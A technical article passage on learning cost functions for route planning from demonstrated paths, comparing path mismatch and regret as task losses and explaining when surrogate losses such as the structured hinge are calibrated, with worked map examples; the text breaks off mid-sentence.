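# Surrogate losses and task loss when learning cost functions from demonstrations

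## Learning a cost function and judging it by the planned path

Imitation learning trains a machine to behave as an expert does, using recorded examples of the expert's behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that copy the behaviour directly and methods that try to recover the objective behind it, so that a machine can pursue the same objective in new situations. The second approach is called inverse optimal control, inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimization, and route planning is one of its main practical uses. In route planning, the objective is a cost function, which assigns a number to every stretch of road or ground, and a search algorithm finds the path with the lowest total.

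*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) addressed this problem for mobile robots that drive across open country. Such a robot's perception software produces features such as slope, elevation and vegetation, but its planning software needs a single cost for each location. Engineers used to convert the features into costs with hand-made rules, which they tuned by watching the robot drive. The learning algorithm instead uses paths that an expert draws on a map. An expert who cannot say how many metres of gravel are worth one metre of mud can usually draw the right path straight away.

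### The setting

A context, written x, is one planning problem: a map in the form of a directed graph, a start, a goal, and a list of features for each edge. On a road network an edge might be a road segment, with its length, speed limit and number of lanes as features. If the graph has m edges, a path y is a vector of m zeros and ones, with a one for each edge that the path uses. Y(x) denotes the set of vectors that describe a valid path from start to goal. (Some authors put costs on vertices, or treat segments as nodes and turns as edges. The mathematics is the same.)

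The cost function turns the features of each edge into a number. Stacked together these numbers form a cost vector c, and the cost of a path is the sum over its edges, c·y. The planner returns the cheapest path:

ŷ(c) = the y in Y(x) that minimises c·y

Dijkstra's algorithm solves this exactly by exploring outward from the start in order of accumulated cost. A* adds an estimate of the remaining cost, which steers the search towards the goal. A* needs strictly positive costs, so Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, learn the logarithm of the cost and exponentiate it before planning.

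The simplest cost function gives each feature a weight and sets the cost of an edge to the weighted sum w·f, where w is the list of weights and f is the edge's feature list. The cost of a path then depends only on the path's feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described each taxi route in Pittsburgh by 22 such totals: the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each type. Two routes with the same 22 totals have the same cost under every choice of weights, so training cannot make this model rank one above the other.

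A neural network removes, or at least shifts, that limit. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) uses a convolutional network to turn an image of a terrain map from the video game Warcraft II into a grid of costs, which Dijkstra's algorithm then searches. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) also feeds in the driver's characteristics, the departure time and the state of traffic, so two drivers facing the same roads can have different costs. Both papers leave the planner unchanged and change only the source of c.

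### Why learn costs and not actions

The obvious alternative is a classifier that predicts the next step from the current position. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich tried this on their terrain data, giving the classifier the same local features as their cost learner, plus the distance and direction to the goal. It predicted the next step correctly between 70 and 85 per cent of the time, but the resulting paths still matched the expert's poorly. This is unsurprising, because if errors were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get twenty steps in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time.

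Ratliff and colleagues argue in *Learning to Search* that a more serious problem is that a next-step classifier needs features at the current position that encode the distant consequences of each turn. For example, a road that looks good at the current position may end at a river five kilometres on. A planner finds the river by searching, but the classifier can account for it only if an engineer has already built that information into a feature. A series of individually plausible turns may also fail to reach the goal, whereas every path the planner returns is valid by construction.

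Reusing learned costs on new problems also takes fewer parameters and less computation than reusing a learned policy. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares the parameter counts in the tabular case. A table of costs needs one entry per state and action, or S × A entries for S states and A actions, whatever the destination. A policy needs a separate rule for each destination, so its table has S² × A entries. For a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, that is 3,000 entries against three million. The cost of each edge can be computed once and stored in a database for a fast graph search to use on each route request, whereas a learned policy would have to run again at every step of every request.

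Demonstrations can never single out one cost function, because doubling every cost leaves the optimal path unchanged and a cost function that is zero everywhere makes every path optimal. This ambiguity matters less when the costs are used only for planning. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021) observes that a network feeding a shortest-path planner need not learn the exact costs, since only the optimal trajectories matter. Kim and colleagues interpret the learned costs as travel times that the driver perceives, so they add a penalty that keeps the costs near observed travel times. A user who only wants good routes does not need this penalty and can judge the cost function entirely by the planned paths.

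### Two task losses

The task loss is the quantity by which one finally judges the planned path, and there are two natural candidates.

Path mismatch counts the edges in the planned path that are absent from the demonstrated path. For a planned path ŷ and a demonstrated path y, it is the sum of ŷ_e(1 − y_e) over all edges e. Ratliff and colleagues used nearly the same count in 2006, with states in place of edges, and found that a smoothed version that penalized near misses less worked somewhat better. Ziebart and colleagues instead report the percentage of route distance the two paths share. The Google Maps study reports how often the two paths match exactly, along with intersection over union, which is the number of edges in both paths divided by the number in at least one of them.

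These variants can rank plans differently. The plain count favours plans with few edges, because a plan's mismatch cannot exceed its number of edges. Against a ten-edge demonstration, a two-edge plan with no edge in common has mismatch 2, while a ten-edge plan that gets seven edges right has mismatch 3. Intersection over union gives them 0 and 7/13, so it ranks the ten-edge plan higher. When all routes have the same number of edges, as in the examples below, the variants rank plans the same way.

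True-cost regret starts from the assumption that the demonstrator has a cost function of her own, c*, and measures how much the planned path costs by that standard above the best path available:

regret = c*·ŷ − (the lowest value of c*·y over all paths in Y(x))

Mismatch and regret can rank routes in opposite orders. Suppose a driver takes a four-edge route that takes 20 minutes. A second route shares no edges with hers and would take 21 minutes, so planning it gives a mismatch of 4 and a regret of one minute. A third route replaces one of her edges with a slow ferry and would take 35 minutes, so planning it gives a mismatch of 1 and a regret of 15 minutes.

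Only mismatch can be measured from demonstrations alone, by counting where the two recorded paths differ. Regret requires c*, which nobody observes. In the formal model of *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021), the learner sees the action that the expert would have taken, but never the cost that its own action incurred. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its problem with "smart predict, then optimize", a related problem in which the training data include the costs. Logged travel times are not enough to compute regret, since a driver may also care about safety, stress or fuel. Researchers can compute regret exactly on synthetic data such as the Warcraft maps, where each type of terrain has a fixed cost that they know and the network does not.

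Demonstrations still give some information about c*. If the demonstrator is optimal, no other path in the same context had a lower cost under c* than the one she took. Besbes and colleagues work with the set of all cost vectors that satisfy this condition for every demonstration. This set determines the worst-case regret of a given plan, but not its actual regret. Mismatch has the further advantage of making sense even when there is no true cost. Maximum margin planning explicitly aims to mimic the demonstrated paths, whether or not the expert was minimising anything.

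### Risk on new contexts

A cost function is useful only if it works on contexts that the learner has not seen. The usual assumption is that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the demonstrated path Y in each context x follows a distribution p(y | x). The risk of a cost function is its expected task loss on a new context and its demonstrated path. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) uses this definition for structured outputs in general, which include paths. Excess risk is the risk minus the lowest attainable risk.

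Fatemi and colleagues assume that the expert's choice is a deterministic function of the context, so the lowest attainable risk is zero. Besbes and colleagues drop the distribution over contexts and guard against the worst possible new problem. Neither simplification holds for real drivers, and the lowest attainable mismatch is usually well above zero.

The evaluation needs a rule for paths that tie for the lowest cost. If the cost function is zero everywhere, all paths tie, so a test that only requires the demonstrated path to be among the lowest-cost paths would give this cost function a perfect score. Fatemi and colleagues therefore distinguish this lenient test from a strict one, which requires the single path that the planner returns to be the expert's. Risk here always refers to the path that the planner returns.

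### Why the task loss gives no gradient

Gradient descent, the standard way to train both linear models and neural networks, fails on the average training-set mismatch because a small change in the learned costs usually leaves the planned route, and therefore the mismatch, unchanged. Suppose that in one context the planner returns route A at a learned cost of 10, while the demonstrator took route B, which has a learned cost of 11 and shares no edge with A. The mismatch is 4. If the cost of one edge of A rises by 0.1, the planner still returns A, and the mismatch stays at 4 until the increase reaches 1, when the two routes tie. Just past that point, the planner switches to B and the mismatch drops to 0.

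The mismatch is a piecewise constant function of the costs. A graph has finitely many simple paths, so the space of cost vectors divides into finitely many regions, one per path, and the loss is constant within each. Vlastelica and colleagues point out that the gradient exists almost everywhere but is zero, so it gives no direction in which to move. On the boundaries between regions, the gradient does not exist. True-cost regret is also piecewise constant, because it depends on the learned costs only through the path that the planner returns. Averaging over the training set does not help, since an average of finitely many piecewise constant functions is still piecewise constant.

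One could estimate the effect of larger changes by moving each parameter a good distance and replanning. This is conceivable with 22 weights, but a neural network would require too many planner calls. In either case the loss surface is not convex, so a descent method can stop at a poor solution.

Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a different function of the costs that is easier to optimise. Three families dominate the work on paths:

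- The structured hinge loss charges the cost function whenever the demonstrated path fails to be cheaper than every other path by a margin that grows with that path's mismatch.
- The maximum-entropy log-likelihood treats the demonstrated path as a random choice, in which cheaper paths are exponentially more probable, and raises the probability of the paths on record.
- Direct methods keep the mismatch itself and smooth the planner's response to the costs, for instance by adding random noise to them or by interpolating between the steps of the staircase.

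All three surrogate losses give a usable gradient. Calibration theory addresses whether following that gradient also reduces the task risk, and the answer depends on how demonstrators behave when they disagree.

### Two maps

Demonstrators usually disagree. Kim and colleagues cite field studies in which typically only 40 to 60 per cent of travellers take the objectively fastest path, even after allowing for congestion. Some of this variation is noise, because people miss turns and records are imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, had to reconstruct their taxi routes from sparse GPS readings. Some of it is preference. One driver may dislike motorways and another traffic lights, so a data set that pools them contains several cost functions. Osa and colleagues list the choice of which expert to imitate among the field's basic design questions. The rest comes from features that nobody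 recorded, such as a closed lane, a school run or a passenger in a hurry. Without those features, a model can't distinguish drivers who faced different situations from drivers who made different choices in the same situation.

Two small maps illustrate the consequences. In each, exactly three routes lead from start to goal, each with four edges. Demonstrators take route A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.32 and C with probability 0.28. In Map 1, no two routes share an edge. In Map 2, route A again shares no edges with the others, but B and C share three edges and differ only at a river crossing, where they take different bridges between the same two junctions.

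In Map 1, every wrong guess has a mismatch of 4. Planning A is wrong with probability 0.60, so its expected mismatch is 4 × 0.60 = 2.40. For B it is 4 × 0.68 = 2.72, and for C it is 4 × 0.72 = 2.88.

In Map 2 the calculation for A is the same, since A shares nothing with the others. If the planner returns B, the mismatch is 4 when the demonstrator takes A and 1 when the demonstrator takes C, so the expected mismatch is 0.40 × 4 + 0.28 × 1 = 1.88. If the planner returns C, the expected mismatch is 0.40 × 4 + 0.32 × 1 = 1.92.

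| Planned route | Probability of demonstration | Expected mismatch, Map 1 | Expected mismatch, Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | **2.40** | 2.40 |
| B | 0.32 | 2.72 | **1.88** |
| C | 0.28 | 2.88 | 1.92 |

The Bayes-optimal plan is the path with the lowest expected task loss in a context. It is A in Map 1 and B in Map 2, although the route probabilities are the same in both maps and A is the most frequent route. Six in ten drivers use the road that B and C share, so a planner that takes it gets most of their path right even when it picks the wrong bridge. Under a task loss that counts only exact matches, A would be the best plan in both maps. A planner that returns A in Map 2 has an excess risk of 2.40 − 1.88 = 0.52 edges. More demonstrations of the same kind will not reduce this excess if the training method settles on the most frequent route.

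The lowest attainable risk depends on which features the data record. Suppose that everyone who takes A in Map 2 does so because of rush-hour traffic, and that the other drivers travel at quieter times. Once the data include the hour, Map 2 splits into two contexts. During rush hour, A is always right. At other times, B has probability 0.32/0.60, or about 0.53, and planning B gives an average loss of 0.47 edges. Over all drivers, the lowest risk falls from 1.88 to 0.28. This reduction is the argument for models like that of Kim and colleagues, which take in the driver and the traffic as well as the road. No cost function can remove the disagreement that remains once every recorded feature is in use.

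The Bayes-optimal plan is a shortest path when each edge e has cost 1 − p_e, where the edge marginal p_e is the probability that a demonstrated path in this context uses e. Each edge in a plan adds one to the mismatch exactly when the demonstrator avoids it, so the plan's expected mismatch is the sum of 1 − p_e over its edges. In Map 2, the three shared edges have marginal 0.60 and B's own bridge has 0.32, which gives 3 × 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.88, as before. Dijkstra's algorithm can therefore find the Bayes-optimal plan if it has suitable edge costs. A cost function that can assign any cost to any edge can always provide them, but a linear function of a few features may not be able to. Even a flexible function will do so only if minimising the surrogate loss leads to such costs.

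## What it means for a training loss to bound the planning loss

Two properties of a surrogate loss can justify hoping that a small training loss leads to good plans. A surrogate is an upper bound if it is at least as large as the task loss for every cost function and every demonstrated path, so when the surrogate is near zero, the task loss is too. A surrogate is calibrated if the excess task risk goes to zero whenever the excess surrogate risk does, even when neither risk can reach zero. The difference between these properties matters for route data, where drivers disagree.

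### Upper bounds when demonstrators vary

If the surrogate is never below the mismatch, the same holds for their averages over contexts and demonstrations, so the surrogate risk is never below the task risk. This bound is enough to keep the mismatch small when the expert always takes the same path in a given context and some cost function gives each of those paths the lowest cost by a clear margin. Training can then bring a typical margin-based surrogate close to zero, so the mismatch must also be close to zero.

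The argument is much weaker in Map 2, where routes B and C overlap. The lowest attainable mismatch there is 1.88 edges, so any surrogate that upper-bounds the mismatch must have a risk of at least 1.88. If training ends with a surrogate risk of 3, the expected mismatch is at most 3. But even the worst of the three routes has an expected mismatch of only 2.40, so the bound, though correct, does not help to choose between them.

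An upper bound is also of little use as a certificate after training, because anyone with held-out demonstrations can count the mismatch directly. It matters more whether lowering the surrogate moves the planner towards the best path. In *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien point out that earlier work had bounded the task risk by surrogates such as the structured hinge without addressing this. Even with infinite data, minimising the bound might not minimise the task loss.

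### Neither property implies the other

A context with two routes is enough to show how the properties differ. Let A and B share no edges, and let a wrong plan count as a loss of 1 rather than 4 edges. Define the margin α as the cost of the other route minus the cost of the demonstrated route. The planner is right when α is positive and wrong when α is negative, and a tie counts as an error. A surrogate loss is then a function φ(α), and it is an upper bound on the planning loss if it is at least 1 for α ≤ 0 and never negative.

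Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, give an example of an upper bound that is not calibrated:

φ(α) = e^(−2α) if α ≤ 0, and e^(−α) if α > 0

This function is convex and falls to zero as the margin grows, but minimizing it can fail to favour the route most drivers take. Suppose that 60 per cent of drivers take A and the rest take B, and start from costs at which the routes tie. Lowering A's cost by a small amount g reduces the loss on the A drivers by about g but raises the loss on the B drivers by about 2g, because the function is twice as steep on the negative side. The average change is −0.6g + 0.4 × 2g = +0.2g. Lowering B's cost by g instead changes the average by −0.4g + 0.6 × 2g = +0.8g. The surrogate risk is therefore lowest at the tie.

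A cost function that gives B the lower cost by 0.001 has a surrogate risk only about 0.0008 above the minimum. The planner still returns B, which is wrong for 60 per cent of drivers, while the best choice is wrong for 40 per cent. Shrinking the cost difference further brings the excess surrogate risk arbitrarily close to zero but leaves the excess task risk at 0.2.

Calibration does not imply an upper bound either, because it concerns only excess risk. Multiplying a surrogate by 0.01 changes neither its minimisers nor its calibration, but can push it below the task loss. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−α)), is calibrated for two routes, but at a tie it equals about 0.69, which is less than 1. Dividing it by ln 2 turns it into an upper bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, in the two-route case, every non-negative calibrated loss becomes an upper bound under some positive scaling, which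 may be why the two properties are so often confused. Rescaling cannot make an uncalibrated surrogate calibrated.

### The hinge and logistic losses with two routes

Choosing between two routes is binary classification, where the theory is simplest. The problem in the example above comes from the kink at zero. If φ has the same downward slope on both sides of zero, then lowering A's cost by a small amount g reduces the surrogate risk by 0.6g and increases it by 0.4g, up to a common factor. The risk therefore falls when the costs move towards the majority's route, however small the majority. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex function of the margin is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

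The hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss are both calibrated. The hinge loss has a kink at α = 1, but this does not affect calibration because the loss is differentiable at zero, with slope −1. The logistic loss is smooth and has slope −1/2 at zero.

The hinge and logistic losses have different minimisers. Let η be the share of drivers who take A. With the hinge loss, the best cost gap in favour of A is 1 for any η strictly between 0.5 and 1, so it depends only on which route is more popular. With the logistic loss, the best gap is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.04 for a share of 0.51 and 4.6 for a share of 0.99, so the share can be calculated from the gap. With two routes and equal penalties for error, knowing the share as well as the more popular route does not change the plan.

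### The calibration function

The general definitions need the notion of conditional risk, which is the expected loss within a single context. Let q_y be the probability that a demonstrator in this context takes path y. Let L be the task loss and S the surrogate loss. For a cost vector c, the conditional risks are

ℓ(c, q) = the sum over y of q_y L(ŷ(c), y)

s(c, q) = the sum over y of q_y S(c, y)

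Subtracting the lowest attainable value from each conditional risk gives the excess conditional risks, written δℓ(c, q) and δs(c, q). Osokin and colleagues state all of this for scores, predicting the output with the highest score. A path's score is the negative of its cost, so the highest-scoring path is the lowest-cost path.

A surrogate is Fisher consistent if, for all probabilities q, exactly minimising its expected value also minimises the expected task loss. Calibration requires that the expected task loss approach its minimum whenever the expected surrogate approaches its infimum. This definition is useful when the surrogate has no minimum. For example, if every driver takes A, the logistic loss keeps falling as the learned cost of A falls. The two properties are equivalent for continuous surrogates that are bounded from below, which include every loss in common use here.

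The calibration function turns this yes-or-no property into a number:

H(ε) = the infimum of δs(c, q) over all c and q for which δℓ(c, q) ≥ ε

H(0.5) is the smallest excess surrogate risk (or the limit that such risks approach) among all combinations of a cost vector and a mix of demonstrators for which the planned path is at least half an edge worse than the best one. If H(0.5) is 0.02, then any cost vector whose excess surrogate risk is below 0.02 gives a plan less than half an edge worse than the best. Larger values of H are therefore better. If H(ε) is zero for some positive ε, the surrogate is not calibrated, because a plan can be at least ε worse than the best even when the surrogate risk is arbitrarily close to its minimum.

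With two routes, both functions have closed forms. Suppose that A has share η = 0.7. For the hinge loss, the lowest surrogate risk that still allows the wrong plan is 1, which occurs at a tie. At the best gap, the surrogate risk is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The difference of 0.4 equals the excess task risk of planning B, 0.7 − 0.3. The same calculation for other shares gives H(ε) = ε for the hinge loss.

For the logistic loss, H(ε) is ln 2 minus the entropy of a coin with bias (1 + ε)/2. To guarantee an excess task risk below 0.4, training must bring the excess logistic risk below 0.082. The threshold is 0.020 for a target of 0.2 and 0.005 for a target of 0.1, so halving the target cuts the allowed excess logistic risk to roughly a quarter. In *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019) prove that H also grows at most quadratically near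 zero for the other smooth calibrated surrogates they study. This growth rate alone does not make the hinge loss a better choice, because H depends on the surrogate's scale, and doubling the loss doubles H.

### From one context to all contexts

The calibration function applies to one context at a time, but training minimises an average over contexts. To extend it to the average, let Ȟ be a convex, non-decreasing function that never exceeds H.

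1. In each context x, the definition of H gives H(δℓ) ≤ δs. Since Ȟ is no larger than H, it follows that Ȟ(δℓ) ≤ δs.
2. Averaging over contexts, the mean of Ȟ(δℓ) is at most the mean of δs, which is the excess surrogate risk of the whole cost function.
3. Jensen's inequality for convex functions puts Ȟ(mean of δℓ) at or below the mean of Ȟ(δℓ). The mean of δℓ is the excess task risk.
4. Together these give Ȟ(excess task risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

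So if training brings the excess surrogate risk below Ȟ(ε), the excess task risk is below ε. This is the excess-risk bound.

The calibration function H must be convex because errors can concentrate in a few contexts. Bartlett and colleagues construct a rather artificial two-route loss that is calibrated but whose H is not convex. The loss is 4 for α ≤ 0 and 0 for α > 0, except that it is 3 at α = −1 and 2 at α = 1. Its H is the smaller of 4ε and (5ε + 1)/2.

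Suppose that in half of the contexts, every driver takes A, but the learned cost of B is exactly 1 lower than that of A. The excess surrogate risk in those contexts is 3 and the excess task risk is 1. Both are zero in the other half, so the averages are 1.5 and 0.5. Since H(0.5) = 1.75, applying H directly to the averages would imply that a surrogate excess of 1.5 guarantees a task excess below 0.5, when it is exactly 0.5. The largest convex function below H is 3ε, which equals 1.5 at ε = 0.5, so it gives a correct bound of at most 0.5 on the average task excess.

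Convex two-route losses don't need this precaution, because H is already convex. In general, the zero function always qualifies as Ȟ, but it gives a trivial bound. Osokin and colleagues cite Tong Zhang's result that, with finitely many outputs, a useful Ȟ exists whenever H(ε) is positive for every positive ε. Calibration in each context then carries over to the population.

The bound covers the worst case over all distributions of contexts and demonstrators. In the two-route case, Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better bound of this form holds for all of them. Some distributions allow a stronger guarantee. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that if every path other than the best is at least δ worse in every context, the excess task risk is exactly zero once the excess surrogate risk is below H(δ) in each context. This is because choosing any other path would add at least δ to the task loss.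 In Map 1, where no routes share edges, the second-best route is 0.32 edges worse than the best. In Map 2, the gap between B and C is only 0.04, so the excess surrogate risk must be much smaller to meet this condition, although confusing B with C would also add very little to the task loss.

### Three or more routes

With two routes, whether minimising the surrogate loss leads to the right prediction depends on the slope of one function at one point. In *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, Tewari and Bartlett (2007) explain geometrically why the condition is more complicated with more routes. Each setting of the scores gives one surrogate loss for each possible demonstration, and these losses are the coordinates of a point. Minimising the surrogate risk amounts to sliding a plane, tilted according to the probabilities q, until it just touches the set of all such points.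 If the set has a corner, planes with different tilts can touch it at the same place. The same scores are then optimal for different probabilities, and if the best prediction differs between those probabilities, no rule for reading a prediction off the scores can be right for all of them.

This happened with the kinked loss, where a tie was optimal whether 60 or 40 per cent of drivers took A. With two routes there is only one kind of tie to check. With three, all of them can tie, or two can tie while the third has a higher cost, and the vast number of paths on a road network allows many more kinds of tie. Tewari and Bartlett found that many natural extensions of binary losses are not calibrated for several classes. The standard multiclass extension of the hinge loss, for example, is calibrated only when some class has probability at least one half.

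Their analysis treats all errors as equally bad, as in Map 1. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) extends it to arbitrary task losses, each written as a matrix with one entry for each pair of demonstrated and predicted outputs. In Map 1 every entry for a wrong route is 4, while in Map 2 the two entries that pair B with C are 1. Whether a surrogate is calibrated depends on both the surrogate and this matrix.

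The two maps show that information about overlap between routes has to enter somewhere, either through the surrogate or through the step that turns the trained model into a path. A surrogate that depends only on the costs of the three routes and on which one the demonstrator took ignores how many edges the routes share. The probabilities are the same in both maps, and each route has at least one edge to itself, so edge costs can produce any combination of route costs. The surrogate therefore has the same minimisers in both maps. If the planner then returns the cheapest route, it makes the same choice in both. But the best plan is A in Map 1 and B in Map 2, so that choice is wrong in at least one of them.

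### The role of decoding

That last step is the decoding rule. The default is to plan on the learned costs, but the mathematics allows other rules. Calibration is a property of the surrogate, the task loss and the decoding rule together.

Tewari and Bartlett illustrate the point with a contrived two-class example. The loss max(1 + α, 0)² is lower for negative margins, so minimising it gives the less likely class the higher score. The loss is still consistent if the classifier always predicts the class with the lower score.

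A more practical case is a model that assigns the routes of Map 2 their exact probabilities. Returning its most probable route gives A, while planning on edge costs of one minus the model's edge marginals gives B, the best plan. The two cases differ only in the decoding rule. Nowak-Vila and colleagues make the same distinction for log-likelihood training in general. It is not calibrated for any particular task loss when the prediction is the most probable output, but it is calibrated for a family of task losses when the decoding rule uses marginals. If the task loss later changes to count only exact matches, the same model can be kept and its most probable route returned instead.

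Changing the decoding rule can require more learned scores and harder computation, as ranking shows. A search engine commonly learns one score for each of r documents and sorts them by score. For two standard measures of ranking quality, pairwise disagreement and mean average precision, no convex surrogate on r scores is calibrated when sorting is the decoding rule. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove the stronger result that, under any decoding rule, a calibrated convex surrogate for these measures needs a number of learned scores that grows with the square of r. For mean average precision, about r²/2 scores suffice, but turning them into a ranking means solving a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard in general. Planning on learned costs is fast and convenient, as sorting is, but this does not guarantee calibration.

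### Every possible cost function

The classical definition also assumes that training may choose among all possible scoring functions. Bartlett and colleagues make this assumption so that they can study the error from replacing the task loss with a surrogate separately from the errors due to finite data and a limited class of functions. In route planning, the assumption means that the costs in one context place no restriction on the costs in any other, so the lowest surrogate risk overall is the average of the lowest risks in each context.

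A model with 22 weights does not have this freedom, since a weight that improves the result on one map may worsen it on another. Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, note that calibration can be of limited value when the class of scoring functions is restricted. Calibration is not always necessary either. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, give an example of linearly separable data on which the multiclass hinge loss, which is not calibrated, produces classifiers whose error goes to zero.

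### What a surrogate guarantees when it is not calibrated

A surrogate can fail the calibration test by a little or a lot. Osokin and colleagues call a surrogate consistent up to level η if H(ε) is positive for every ε above η. Here η is a level of excess risk, not the share of drivers on a route. The smallest such η is a floor, and the excess-risk bound still works for any target above it, so enough training will bring the excess task risk down to that target. Below the floor, H is zero and there is no guarantee, although the plans may still turn out better on particular data. A floor of 0.01 edges would be negligible, but a floor of two edges on four-edge routes would make the surrogate hard to defend.

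Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, derive a bound on H that remains useful in such cases. It applies to the quadratic surrogate, which fits each output's score to the negative of its task loss by least squares. That surrogate is calibrated if the model can represent the necessary scores, so here the floor comes from limits on the scores. In simplified form, the bound is

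H(ε) ≥ (ε − η)² / K for ε > η

Here η measures how much of the task loss the allowed scores cannot represent, and K depends on the allowed scores but not on the task loss. The true floor may be lower than this η, because the formula is only a lower bound on H.

In Map 2, suppose that the model sees identical features on the two bridges, so B and C always have the same score, and that the planner breaks the tie by returning C. If every demonstrator in some context takes B, the planner is wrong by one edge however long training continues, so the floor is one edge. Struminsky and colleagues find the same pattern for outputs arranged in a tree, when the model gives all outputs in a group the same score. Their floor is the largest loss between two members of the same group.

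This example also shows why the baseline for excess risk matters. Osokin and colleagues compare the plan with the best that the allowed scores can achieve. They would count no excess here, because a model that cannot tell the bridges apart always returns C rather than B. Struminsky and colleagues would count an excess of one edge, because they compare the plan with the best of all plans. Their baseline is the relevant one for a user who wants to know how far the route is from the best available.

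A lower floor can make training slower. Osokin and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent reaches an expected excess task risk below ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/Ȟ(ε)², with each step using one new demonstration. In the tree example, splitting the outputs into smaller groups lowers the floor, but it also lowers H at targets the coarser model could already reach, because the model has more scores to learn. A coarse model can therefore reach a moderate target above its floor with far fewer demonstrations than a calibrated model needs.

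For mean average precision with five documents, Struminsky and colleagues computed numerically that learning five scores and sorting them leaves a floor of about 0.08 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. Removing the floor requires learning 15 scores and solving the harder decoding problem. Many users would accept that floor to decode by sorting, but it rises with the number of documents. The bound covers only the quadratic surrogate, so it gives no comparable figure for the structured hinge loss.

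Other researchers keep the uncalibrated surrogate and prove that it is consistent as long as the demonstrations are not too noisy. Struminsky and colleagues object that such conditions are usually impossible to verify on real data, and this is plainly a problem for route data, where many contexts contain a single recorded trip. One such condition is the dominant path condition, which requires one path in each context to have probability at least one half. Neither Map 1 nor Map 2 satisfies it, and the field studies that Kim and colleagues cite suggest that it would often be in doubt for a data set that pools many drivers.

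## The structured hinge loss

Maximum margin planning trains its cost function on the structured hinge loss, which compares the demonstrated path with every other path in the same context. Each rival path has to cost more than the demonstrated path by a margin equal to the rival's mismatch, and the loss is the largest shortfall. For a cost vector c and a demonstrated path y, it is

S(c, y) = the largest value of c·y − c·y′ + L(y′, y) over all paths y′ in Y(x)

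where L(y′, y) is the number of edges in y′ that are absent from y. The demonstrated path is itself a candidate for y′, with a value of 0, so the loss is never negative. A rival that replaces one bridge has to cost at least 1 more than the demonstration, and a four-edge rival that shares nothing with it has to cost at least 4 more. Ratliff and colleagues chose a margin that grows with the mismatch so that very bad paths must look much worse than the expert's, while a path that is almost right can cost almost the same.

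A margin means little if the cost function can simply grow. If the demonstrated path is cheaper than its rivals by any amount at all, multiplying every weight by a large number makes the gap as wide as required. The training objective therefore penalises large weights:

R(w) = the average of S over the training examples + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When costs are linear in the weights, each S is a maximum of linear functions, so R is convex and training can't get stuck at a poor local minimum.

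### One training step

Suppose the features of an edge are its kilometres of gravel and of mud, and the current weights are 2 per kilometre of gravel and 3.5 per kilometre of mud. The expert takes a gravel road with four edges of 1 km each, which costs 8. A rival track also has four edges, each with 0.25 km of gravel and 0.5 km of mud, so it costs 2 × 1 + 3.5 × 2 = 9. The planner already returns the expert's road, but the track costs only 1 more, which is less than the margin of 4.

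1. Subtract the mismatch from the edge costs. Every edge off the demonstrated path becomes cheaper by 1, so the cost of the track falls from 9 to 5. The gravel road still costs 8.
2. Plan on the altered map. The planner returns the track, and the loss is 8 − 5 = 3.
3. Compare feature totals. The road has 4 km of gravel and no mud, and the track has 1 km of gravel and 2 km of mud. The difference, (3, −2), is the slope of the loss with respect to the two weights.
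4. Move the weights against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, they become 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and 3.5 + 0.2 = 3.7.

The road now costs 6.8 and the track 9.1, so the loss has fallen to 1.7. Two more steps widen the gap to 4.9. The planner then returns the gravel road even on the altered map, so the feature totals match and this example no longer changes the weights. The penalty, omitted here, would also shrink every weight a little at each step. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues compare the altered map to a handicap in training that improves performance at test time.

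Where two paths tie on the altered map, the loss has a kink and no gradient. Either path gives a subgradient, the slope of a linear function that touches the loss at that point and never rises above it. A single subgradient step can increase the objective. Ratliff and colleagues show that a small constant step size quickly brings the weights into a region around the minimum, while steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t reach the minimum itself, but more slowly.

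Subtracting the mismatch can make an edge cost negative, but Dijkstra's algorithm and A* require nonnegative costs. In the linear version, Ratliff and colleagues keep every edge cost in the training maps above a positive constant. When a step violates this limit, they repeatedly correct the most violated constraint. For edge costs to stay positive after the subtraction, the constant has to exceed the largest amount subtracted from any edge, which is 1 in this example.

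For a nonlinear cost function, only the last step changes. Ratliff and colleagues label the edges on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1, fit a regression from edge features to these labels, and add a multiple of the fitted function to the logarithm of the cost. This raises the cost of terrain that the planner used but the expert avoided.

### Why the mismatch has to add up over edges

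Computing the loss means finding the worst rival among a number of paths that can grow exponentially with the size of the map. A single call to the planner can do this because the mismatch is a sum over edges. Each edge of y′ adds 1 − y_e to it, so

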